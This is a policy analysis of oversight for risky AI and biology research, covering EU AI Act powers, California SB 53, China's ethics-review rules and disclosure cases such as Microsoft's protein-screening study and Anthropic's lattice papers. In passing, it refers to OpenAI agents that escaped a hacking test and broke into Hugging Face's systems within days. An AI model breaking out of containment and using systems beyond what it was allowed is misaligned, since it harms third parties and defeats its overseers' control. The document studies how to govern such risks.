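1. **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying.
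2. **Evaluation.** Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with certain obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has brought to light, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
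4. **Fines.** Article 101 sets a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

The Commission can therefore tell a company to take a model off the market and fine it for refusing. Scannell is wrong if he means that the AI Office has no say over a model's availability. But he is right that a restriction achieves little once a model is freely available online, and that the main sanction is financial. A very rich company could in theory pay the fine and keep selling.

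The Commission's procedural rules appear to go further. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted the day before OpenAI disclosed its incident, lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. To do so, it needs only evidence that appears at first sight to show a breach (a *prima facie* finding).

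A company might challenge such an order in court, and the outcome is uncertain because the Commission has not yet used the power. Article 93 refers to requests, while the procedural rules refer to orders, and the Commission adopted those rules under articles about evaluations and fining procedures. Article 101 also does not list defiance of an interim measure as grounds for a fine, although the Commission could perhaps fine the company for the underlying breach.

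These powers are strongest over models that a company wants to sell. An order to keep a model off the market would not have affected OpenAI's research prototype. For a model used internally, the Commission's more relevant power is to request measures that reduce a systemic risk, which could include better containment. The Commission would first have to establish that the Act covers the model, and then conduct an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern.

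None of this would be quick enough to stop an experiment that had gone wrong. OpenAI's agents took three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face, while the Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The prospect of a fine could still persuade companies to take more care over containment in advance, if they believe the Act applies to the test.

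### California's rules on internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) expressly covers internal use. The state enacted it on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessment. It must also regularly send the California Office of Emergency Services its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, according to the law firm O'Melveny's guide to the Act. The office must give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents, according to Plural Policy's summary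 of the bill.

The reports on internal use are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Reports of critical safety incidents are also exempt from the state's public-records law.

Confidentiality lets a company describe a weakness to officials without revealing it to attackers, and the company may be more candid if competitors will not see the report. But researchers and journalists cannot check the quality of the assessments, so the office needs staff who can recognise a poor one. The office mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and may have few such staff.

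The Act does not require a company to get permission before it trains, tests or internally uses a model. The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a frontier developer, only two and a half times the value of the free model access that OpenAI gave METR for a single investigation. Damage to a company's reputation may matter more than the fine, but confidential reporting makes that damage less likely.

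Another late change removed contractors from the Act's whistleblower protections. This could matter because some of the riskiest tests take place in outside firms' environments, as Anthropic's did at Irregular, and contractors may be best placed to notice a problem.

### How OpenAI complies

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The document is the published framework that SB 53 requires and, for the EU, a public summary of a fuller safety framework. OpenAI still bases its approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond the law, on its older Preparedness Framework.

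OpenAI divides legal responsibility between two subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU code. The Irish company's board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. This gives European regulators a legal entity in Europe, but the board in Dublin may have little control over an experiment run by another part of the group in San Francisco.

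The framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, which includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It sorts models into three tiers for each of several dangers. A model in the top tier for hacking can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI tests a model against these tiers before release. It must then document why it considers any remaining risk acceptable and describe conditions that might invalidate that judgement. Describing these conditions is useful because such judgements can become outdated, as AISI's did about internet access.

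OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model might evade oversight. It would not clearly require an assessment if staff used an unreleased model that was dangerously good at biology but always followed instructions. SB 53 appears to be broader. In the passage that Pistillo quotes, it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, without limiting this to one kind of risk. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill also defined catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model.

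OpenAI may assess such a model under its Preparedness Framework or its November policy. If it does, the gap is in its public account of compliance rather than its practice. Outsiders cannot tell, because the reports that would show this are confidential. The framework explains how OpenAI reports safety incidents to authorities, but not when or how it sends California its assessments of internal use.

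California's SB 53 clearly covers internal use, but its penalties are small and it mostly produces reports. The EU can demand access to a model and impose very large fines, but it is unclear whether those powers apply to a model that the company never releases. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that SB 53 relies on disclosure to the public, while the EU requires disclosure to regulators. Under SB 53, however, information about internal use stays between the company and the state.

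### The position in Congress

Congress has not given any agency broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated 16 November). The federal rules on life-sciences research apply mainly to recipients of federal funding, so a frontier developer without federal research money has no general federal duty to have its experiments reviewed.

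The Congressional Research Service lists several bills on AI and biology. One, S. 3952, would have NIST develop standards and tools for evaluating AI, and includes provisions against its unintended use for chemical, biological and other threats. Another, S. 4069, would have NIST set standards to make certain biological datasets ready for AI training. Such standards could help medical research, but they would have the opposite effect from the proposed biosecurity data levels, which would make the most hazardous data harder to use. A third bill, S. 4363, concerns the government's own assessment of biological threats. As the research service describes them, none of the three would require a company to get approval before a dangerous experiment.

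These bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. The research service also presents the option of leaving the matter to the executive branch. That would be faster than legislation, but the executive can withdraw a policy just as easily, as the Trump administration did in January 2025 with the reporting rule for large biological models.

Anthropic published its own proposal for legislation in June 2026, a month before the incidents. It covers biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. Frontier developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. A second part deals with how society could prepare for biological and cyber threats.

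The inclusion of automated research is important because companies would do most of it internally, with models that they may not have released. In other respects the proposal resembles what Anthropic and its main competitors already do, so Anthropic might find such a law easier to comply with than a new entrant would. The proposal still deserves consideration, because a legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary one. Its effect would depend on the agency's powers. An agency that only received test results would add little to SB 53, but one that could repeat the tests and order a company to stop would provide a much stronger check than any American regulator does now.

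A federal law could also displace state rules. SB 53 prevents local governments in California from regulating frontier models. If Congress did the same to the states, companies would have one set of rules, but the public could lose California's reports on internal use unless the federal law required something similar.

### Third-party auditing

Audits by independent experts could be a compromise between letting companies review themselves and making them wait for government approval. Auditors could examine training and testing before release, and a government could rely on their findings without employing a large technical staff. They could include specialists in hacking or biology, whom public bodies often struggle to recruit.

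The law currently leaves outside evaluation largely to the companies. Under SB 53, a developer's public report must disclose what part any outside evaluators played in assessing the model, but a company can comply without an independent audit. Under OpenAI's framework, too, the company *may* ask outside experts to assess risks or judge its safeguards.

A company that invites an auditor usually chooses which one and negotiates what it can see. METR's investigation of OpenAI showed how much these terms can matter. METR took no fee, but even an unpaid auditor needs the company's goodwill to get access.

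The Commission's procedural rules show how a regulator could weaken this dependence. The Commission, not the developer, appoints the experts for an official evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or from the Act's scientific panel. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, and a developer that objects to an expert must give reasons.

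The rules on access are just as strong. The Commission can request access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, including everything that employees can use. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This would stop the developer from preparing its model for particular tests or seeing which results worry the regulator.

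Independent experts will be hard to find in sufficient numbers because many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model have recently worked for a developer or under contract with one. The rules do not automatically exclude them, so the Commission can weigh a conflict of interest against the need for expertise. If it is too strict, it may be left with people who do not understand the models, but leniency will leave auditors with the same ties to developers as before. Governments could reduce the problem over time by paying for evaluators who do not depend on the industry for work.

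The public may also learn less from official audits than from voluntary ones, because experts appointed by the Commission must protect business secrets and other confidential information. METR, despite the restrictions it worked under, published a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents had behaved. A law could require auditors to publish their findings without details that would help an attacker, and let the regulator, not the company, decide what to remove.

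An audit also has to happen at the right time. The Commission can order an evaluation when it lacks information or suspects a systemic risk, but a company does not need its approval before starting a hacking test. To prevent OpenAI's incident, an auditor would have needed to examine the test environment in May or June, when the first warnings appeared, and to have the power to stop the tests from restarting.

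## China's ethics-review rules for universities and companies

China requires universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to have a committee review research that raises ethical risks, whoever pays for it. The rules cover technology development as well as science, so on paper a company needs approval to develop a risky model even if it intends to keep the model in-house. In the United States, by contrast, the duty to have research reviewed usually depends on who pays for it, and in the European Union a company can argue that a model it never releases falls outside the law.

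China tightened its research ethics rules after 2018, when it emerged that the scientist He Jiankui had illegally edited the genes of human embryos. In 2022 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, made institutions mainly responsible for ethics review and gave the science ministry overall oversight. CSET translated the policy as *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. According to *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, ethics review has also been the key to China's oversight of dual-use research.

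### The 2023 Measures

China's general ethics-review rules date from September 2023 and took effect on 1 December that year. Ten bodies issued them, including the science, education and industry ministries and the military's science committee. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is an English translation of them.

Review is compulsory for research that uses human participants, personal data or laboratory animals. It is also compulsory for other research that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. This category can include AI research that an American institutional review board would not review, such as training a biological AI model on viral sequences.

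An institution working in a field such as life sciences, medicine or AI must set up its own committee if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas, a term the Measures do not define. An institution without a capable committee must commission another committee to review its research.

Each committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science, ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the institution. The institution must register the committee on a national platform within 30 days and report on its work every year. A normal review runs as follows:

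1. The project leader assesses the ethical risks, using a method that the committee has written. If the project falls within the rules, the leader applies for review and submits the research plan, the source of funding, measures to control the risks and an emergency plan.
2. At least five committee members meet to consider the application, normally within 30 days. They can approve the project, require changes or refuse it, and any decision needs two-thirds of those present.
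3. An applicant who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee.
4. The committee checks approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

Two members of the ethics committee can review low-risk projects without a full meeting. In every case, the committee considers whether the work has scientific and social value and whether its risks are reasonable given the benefits. For algorithms, it also considers fairness, transparency, reliability and whether people can control the system.

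These committees have more power than Stanford's panel, which cannot refuse a grant, or most German committees, which only advise. Starting a project without the required approval is a violation in itself. But the review still begins with the project leader's own assessment, a weakness it shares with the American rules on dual-use research of concern.

### The second stage and its list

Some projects also need approval from outside experts, called "expert reconsideration". The science ministry publishes a list of activities that require it. After an institution's own committee approves a listed project, the institution applies to the provincial authority or the responsible ministry, which convenes a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the original committee. This process resembles the national panel in the July 2026 United States policy but also covers privately funded work.

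The panel generally has 30 days to judge whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and needs a two-thirds majority to approve or reject it. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The committee must also check listed projects about every six months, and the institution must register them on the national platform.

The 2023 list has seven entries, of which three concern AI or closely related technology:

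- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The list has no entry for general-purpose models as such, biological AI models, tests of hacking ability, AI systems that carry out AI research, or the release of model weights. Some of these may qualify indirectly. A chatbot with millions of users could plausibly influence public opinion. An autonomous hacking agent might fall under the third entry, because the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. A separate entry covers the synthesis of new species with major effects on health or the environment, but it probably does not cover a design that exists only on a computer.

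A university or company team training a model to predict how a virus could escape immunity would therefore need approval from its own institution's committee, but probably not from outside experts. The second stage, review by those experts, covers private research, as American critics of rules tied to funding have long wanted. However, its AI entries mostly concern systems that influence people or make automated decisions.

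Even a listed project can skip the second-stage expert review if another approval or registration system already requires compliance with ethical standards. This avoids duplication, but an official who handles registrations could then take the place of a panel of specialists.

### What became of the AI measures

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies published draft rules on AI ethics, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect immediately, though the government did not release it publicly until April. The newsletter Geopolitechs published an unofficial translation in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

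The AI measures build on the 2023 rules and leave them in force. They keep the three AI entries almost word for word. The main changes from the draft are these:

| | August 2025 draft | Final measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must set up a committee** | Institutions with "the necessary prerequisites" | Institutions that meet the 2023 test of sensitive research |
| **Risks the applicant must assess** | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
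| **Outside service centres** | Could review and re-examine projects | Can do both, but not for the same project |
| **Privacy** | No separate criterion | A separate criterion |
| **Emergency review** | 72 hours in all, with 36 for the work before expert re-examination | The same limits |
| **Penalties** | Under the science and technology law and other laws | Also names the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws |

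Under the final rules, whether a company must set up an ethics committee depends on whether its research is sensitive, a term that remains undefined. The draft would have let a company argue that it lacked the conditions for a committee. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The July 2026 American policy does not require experts in AI technology. Applicants must describe their algorithms, data sources, test methods and the products they expect to make.

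The measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they register an algorithm with the authorities, although the Geopolitechs commentary says they do. The Chinese text provides for a further review once the applicant has made changes, but the translation mistakenly lists "approval after modification" as a possible decision.

Small institutions can send projects to a service centre, which local authorities or ministries may set up within an existing organisation. A researcher with no employer must use one. The government wants to lower compliance costs for small firms, according to an explanation of the measures in China Electronics News. The measures sensibly bar a centre from re-examining its own decisions, but they do not stop two centres under the same authority from checking each other's work.

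**Emergency review** is a faster way to approve research during events such as epidemics. The 2023 Measures set a 72-hour limit for this review, and the AI measures add a 36-hour limit for its first stage. The committee can also suspend an experiment that goes wrong, but the rules set no deadline for suspending it.

For dual-use research, the most important change is the removal of "misuse, and abuse" from the risks that applicants must assess. A team building a protein model for vaccine design could truthfully describe its expected use without discussing weapons. A committee may still ask about weapons, because the measures cover any research that may endanger life and health. But none of the six review criteria mentions deliberate misuse, so whether the committee considers it depends largely on a member thinking to raise it.

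The criteria would have been more useful before the hacking tests of July 2026, in which monitoring and containment fell short. Committees should ask whether a system can cope with open environments, whether its developers have plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies, and whether logs record what it does. However, the measures do not specify whether each hacking test needs separate approval or can rely on an earlier one. A check every six or twelve months would also have been too slow to catch agents that broke into another company's systems within days.

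### What is known of practice

*创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) has the best figures on ethics committees. They come from a survey of 313 institutions between May and July 2024, about half a year after the 2023 Measures took effect.

| Type of institution | Surveyed | With a committee | Committees with fewer than seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | 0 |
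| Universities | 99 | 86 (86.9%) | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 (77.8%) | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 17 (19.1%) | 13 |

Only four of the 89 companies had a committee of the required size. The others were not necessarily breaking the rules, since a company can commission an outside committee and might not do sensitive research. But 67 companies reported monitoring ethical risks, so many of them must have done so without their own committee.

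All the institutions surveyed by Xia and colleagues had worked on national research projects in biomedicine and health, so the results are a poor guide to AI developers. The people who ran ethics review at each institution answered the questions, and they may have wanted to present the process favourably. Even so, they reported a shortage of qualified reviewers, inconsistent standards, opaque procedures and gaps in the supervision of ongoing projects.

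An earlier survey by the China Association for Science and Technology, published in 2020, found ethics committees at 87.5% of medical institutions, 17.6% of universities, 5.4% of research institutes and 1% of companies (China Daily, 2023). Committees have probably become more common since then, but the later survey covered only institutions with major research grants, which were more likely to have committees anyway.

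A university may have an ethics committee but not send AI projects to it. Dan Li, of Central South University, examined 42 leading Chinese universities and found that all had ethics committees, but only 12 explicitly required review outside medicine. Computer scientists at the other 30 might reasonably assume that the committee reviewed only medical research.

The AI measures are too recent for a comparable study. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The provinces are to refine their rules, help institutions set up committees and explore service centres. In August a vice-minister spoke only of organising several cities to carry out reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards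 for AI sector* (2026). Neither announcement gives the number of committees, reviews or refusals, or mentions any penalties. It is therefore unclear how often committees have stopped AI projects or whether any company has faced consequences for ignoring the rules.

Scholars disagree about how much the system can achieve. In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024), Zhou, Sun and Zhou welcomed the 2023 list and the expert stage as a new way to handle serious risks. Their paper mainly interprets the text of the rules, which had only recently taken effect. In *Governing at speed*, Zhang (2026) is more sceptical after examining two children's deaths in Chinese gene-therapy trials.

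In one case, the ethics committee of a Shanghai hospital approved a trial without seeing the final report on safety tests in primates. After a six-year-old girl died, the committee concluded that the treatment was "definitely related" to her death, yet public recruitment continued. Foreign media revealed her death and a second one about a year after they happened. Zhang argues that review boards may have little authority once research is under way, even in a city with long experience of ethics review.

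Both cases were medical trials, and two cases that went badly are not enough to judge how most committees behave. They are still a warning for AI, because hospitals have the most established ethics committees in China, and new committees at technology companies are unlikely to find it easier to stop a project that their managers want.

### Who the committees answer to

The strongest argument for the Chinese system is that a project remains subject to the rules even if it moves from a university to a company or replaces a public grant with private money. Joint projects are also easier to handle because partners can recognise one another's reviews, although they may then rely on the most lenient committee. However, the AI measures apply only to work inside mainland China, so a company could avoid them by training a model abroad.

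A company's ethics committee depends on the company for its staff and budget, although the rules require outside members, declarations of conflicts of interest and protection for the committee's independence. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* identifies the same problem in medical institutions and recommends regional centres that are financially independent of them. Investigating violations raises a similar problem, because the institution is the first to investigate its own researchers, although a higher authority investigates the institution itself.

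Service centres could reduce a company's influence over its reviewers, but they would increase the state's. A research arm of the industry ministry is preparing to open a centre that will review companies' AI, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands*. The ministry is also responsible for developing the AI industry. Expert panels must consider China's technological development when they judge a committee's opinion, so a panel might hesitate to stop a project that the government considers strategically important.

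The state has political interests too. CSET says the draft AI rules require committees to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order. The list entry on public opinion could protect people from manipulation, but it could also help the government suppress tools its critics use. A committee would struggle to separate the two aims when the authority above it cares about both.

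Vague criteria also make the committees' work harder. The rules set no threshold for a "strong" effect on behaviour or a "high degree" of autonomy, and provinces can write their own details. Chongqing's guidance, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), lists the management, development, supply and use of AI among the activities that need review, which is much broader than the national wording. The pilot programme may help. It aims to produce more than five standards and a database of ethical-risk cases, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, but these may not cover biological design or hacking.

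Outsiders can check very little of the review process. The rules require committees to publish their procedures but not their decisions. Institutions send annual reports and details of listed projects to a government platform, and the ministries share those records with one another. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* proposes a searchable online registry of review outcomes. A similar registry for AI could omit technical details that would help an attacker and still show how often committees refuse projects and whether they treat companies and universities alike.

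## Dangerous results that cross institutions: Microsoft's protein study and Anthropic's cryptography findings

A review committee can decide only about work under its authority, but a dangerous result can affect organisations that had no part in producing it. Anyone who finds a weakness in a widely used safeguard has to tell the people who can repair it without helping those who would exploit it. Microsoft and Anthropic each faced this problem with no binding procedure. Microsoft's researchers took almost two years to publish, while Anthropic published two weeks after sending its results to outsiders.

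### Microsoft and the DNA suppliers

In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders often failed to recognise them. They worked only on computers, and no American rule then in force appears to have required a review beforehand or a report afterwards. They chose whom to tell, in roughly this order:

1. **Suppliers.** Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing for a workshop in October 2023 with David Baker of the University of Washington. They sent test sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
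2. **The White House.** At the workshop they met Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council. He held the paper in his hand and told them that they probably did not want to distribute it.
3. **A wider repair group.** Suppliers, makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists worked on a fix. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, describe a joint effort across several sectors.
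4. **The public.** The journal *Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025. An internal Microsoft report on the first experiments is dated 27 October 2023, according to Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*.

The group borrowed its method from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker privately and publishes once a fix is available. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group developed and deployed updated algorithms. The updated software still missed a small share of the redesigned sequences.

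Competitors worked together on the repair, including Integrated DNA Technologies and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), Diggans says that everyone in the field has an interest in keeping these tools for legitimate purposes. Cooperation was probably easier because the weakness affected several programs, so no supplier could gain much by publicising a rival's failure. However, the repair has no effect on suppliers that do not screen their orders, and the November 2026 screening policy still allows buyers without federal funding to use such suppliers.

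The government became involved partly by luck. McKelvey gave his advice because he happened to attend the workshop, and he had no evident power to enforce it. A smaller research group with the same finding might not have known whom to ask.

### How a journal and a nonprofit came to control the data

Other scientists needed the data and code to check the study, but the same material could help someone evade screening. *Science* normally expects authors to make it available. Instead, the authors and the journal agreed to give it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva that works on DNA screening.

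Horvitz explained the arrangement in *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers apply for access, a committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant and the purpose are legitimate, and successful applicants sign an agreement on its use. IBBIS can lower the restrictions later, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage hazardous information.

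During the H5N1 dispute, nobody had a settled way to give sensitive details to the researchers who needed them. With IBBIS as custodian, *Science* could publish the conclusions while qualified people could still examine the evidence. Microsoft also no longer decides which critics may see its data.

IBBIS has ties to the study, because one of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, is a co-author and Microsoft endowed the arrangement. There appear to be no public figures on how many applications IBBIS has received or refused. IBBIS also controls only this set of data. Another team with similar design tools could rediscover the weakness and post everything online, which is why it was important to update the screening software before publication.

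### Anthropic's lattice papers

Encryption protects data by making an attacker solve a mathematical problem that would take far too long. Large quantum computers could solve some of the problems in use today, so NIST, the US standards agency, chose replacements, including the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 2026 an unreleased Claude model found a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice they use.

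The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, examined the attack. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each structured part of the lattice and the number of parts stays fixed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts, so the result barely affects them at present. Even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break this way, which makes the attack much less efficient than those already known.

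Disclosure proceeded as follows:

- **Before 16 November:** about 20 lattice specialists met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This comes from Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, whose account appears in Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026).
- **16 November:** Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government, as Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports.
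- **25 to 29 November:** according to Drake, Anthropic moved publication from the 25th to the 27th and then to the 30th. Rumours spread that an AI company had broken widely used encryption.
- **30 November:** Anthropic published four papers, three of which strengthened confidence in a slower type of lattice cryptography. CIRG released its assessment the same day.
- **3 December:** NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

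Drake blamed the rumours on accidental leaks. He said too many people had the drafts and discussed them on Slack instead of an encrypted service such as Signal. Microsoft's group kept its finding much quieter for much longer, although its subject attracted less speculation from financial markets.

### Who could have stopped publication

Anthropic could have kept the papers to itself. It seems to have been the only party with a clear power to do so.

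CIRG advises on how to disclose a break in encryption, and its members serve in a personal capacity. Its website does not mention any formal authority, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). CIRG could have asked for a delay, and a public objection from 21 respected cryptographers would have embarrassed Anthropic, but the company could still have published. CIRG's independence is also hard to judge from outside. According to Drake, two researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, started the group, but it was announced by an Anthropic employee, who described it as independent of the company.

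NIST can revise or withdraw its own standards but does not license mathematical research. Other parts of the government had two weeks to object. A court order blocking publication would have been hard to get, because American constitutional law has a strong presumption against such orders. Cryptographers faced a similar question in 1981, when a study group that included the National Security Agency (NSA) recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Researchers could still ignore the agency's advice.

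Anthropic also didn't need a journal editor's approval, because it posted the papers online itself. None of the people who received drafts could stop publication, but any of them could have made the results public sooner by leaking them.

Publication was reasonable on the available evidence because the attack was impractical, and outsiders could check the work and look for alternatives to the affected lattices. The main argument against publication is that published attacks tend to improve. CIRG expects improvements to this one in the near future but does not know whether they will reduce the computing resources needed to break real systems. CIRG also used AI models to help estimate the resources the attack requires, so its check may have missed some of the same errors as the original work.

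In an earlier case, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme then being considered as a standard. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew the scheme within 17 hours of publication, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. That disclosure was simpler because few people were affected and Anthropic knew who they were. Lattice standards have users all over the world, so Anthropic could not have consulted them all.

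### The unilateralist's curse

Both companies acted carefully, but care by individual companies solves only part of the problem if several groups can make the same discovery. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that several well-meaning groups hold the same dangerous result, any one of them can release it, and each estimates whether release would do more good than harm. The result comes out if even one group is too optimistic, so the most optimistic group effectively decides for all of them. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

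If *n* groups decide independently, and each has probability *p* of wrongly releasing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that they all hold it back. If each group has a 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one release is 19% with two groups and 65% with ten.

The result changes a great deal if the groups' judgements are linked or they decide together:

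| How ten groups decide, each with a 10% chance of error | Chance of wrongful release |
|---|---|
| Separately, with unrelated errors | 65% |
| Separately, but in half of all cases they share one judgement | 38% |
| Separately, but they always share one judgement | 10% |
| By vote, with unrelated errors and at least six needed for release | About 0.015% |

When groups rely on the same evidence and advisers, extra groups add less risk, because they tend to be right or wrong together. A vote also helps only if their errors differ. If one group would mistakenly favor release 10% of the time, ten groups that share its mistakes will vote for release 10% of the time too. It therefore helps for groups to share evidence before deciding, and for some reviewers to form a view before they hear everyone else's.

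Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its measurements, and American groups then published theirs.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that a group in this position talk to the others, follow a common procedure such as a vote, or demand stronger evidence than usual before acting alone. Under this advice, however, a group that is right about an urgent danger may stay silent because others disagree. The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block a project. If ten committees can each veto a harmless project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the project has a 65% chance of being blocked. The cautious reviewers whom Diggans described at the National Academies workshop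 had something close to such a veto.

Nobody knows how many groups could have reproduced Microsoft's finding, so nobody can calculate the risk. But Microsoft reduced the harm another group could do by releasing it, because suppliers had already updated their software. Such a repair works even against people who never agreed to a common procedure.

### Research that moves to a less strict institution

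Strict review at one institution may send a project elsewhere. In the best-measured example, the United States limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001 but did not restrict privately funded work. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated that American publications fell 35% to 40% short of the number otherwise expected, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners drove the recovery.

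The paper concludes that scientists respond strategically to limits on funding. The restriction did delay American research, but scientists with money or connections were best able to work around it. The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research also works through federal funding and could have a similar effect, although its ban on funding certain foreign work closes one way around the limits. Computational projects are even easier to move.

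Committees can also differ enough that a dishonest researcher could get a dangerous study approved by shopping around. In 2009 GAO, the congressional audit office, made up a medical device and sent a deliberately unsafe study of it to three commercial review boards. Two rejected the study and one approved it.

GAO's test shows that shopping for a lenient board can work, but it didn't measure how often people do it. The Food and Drug Administration once considered making researchers disclose earlier reviews of the same study, but dropped the idea in 2006 after finding little sign that the practice was common. There appear to be no comparable figures for AI research. Still, requiring applicants to declare every previous refusal would take little effort, and a second university or company could then at least ask why the first had refused.

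### Findings that stay secret

A company may withhold a result to protect its business, the public, or both. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, but did not release the code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. A DeepMind executive said the company had to balance scientific access against the commercial drug research of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, while *Nature* also cited biosecurity. DeepMind released the code for academic use that November. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason had mattered, and a company has an incentive to emphasise security.

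The security case is clearer for the cryptography discoveries of late 2026. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The announcement did not name the affected systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

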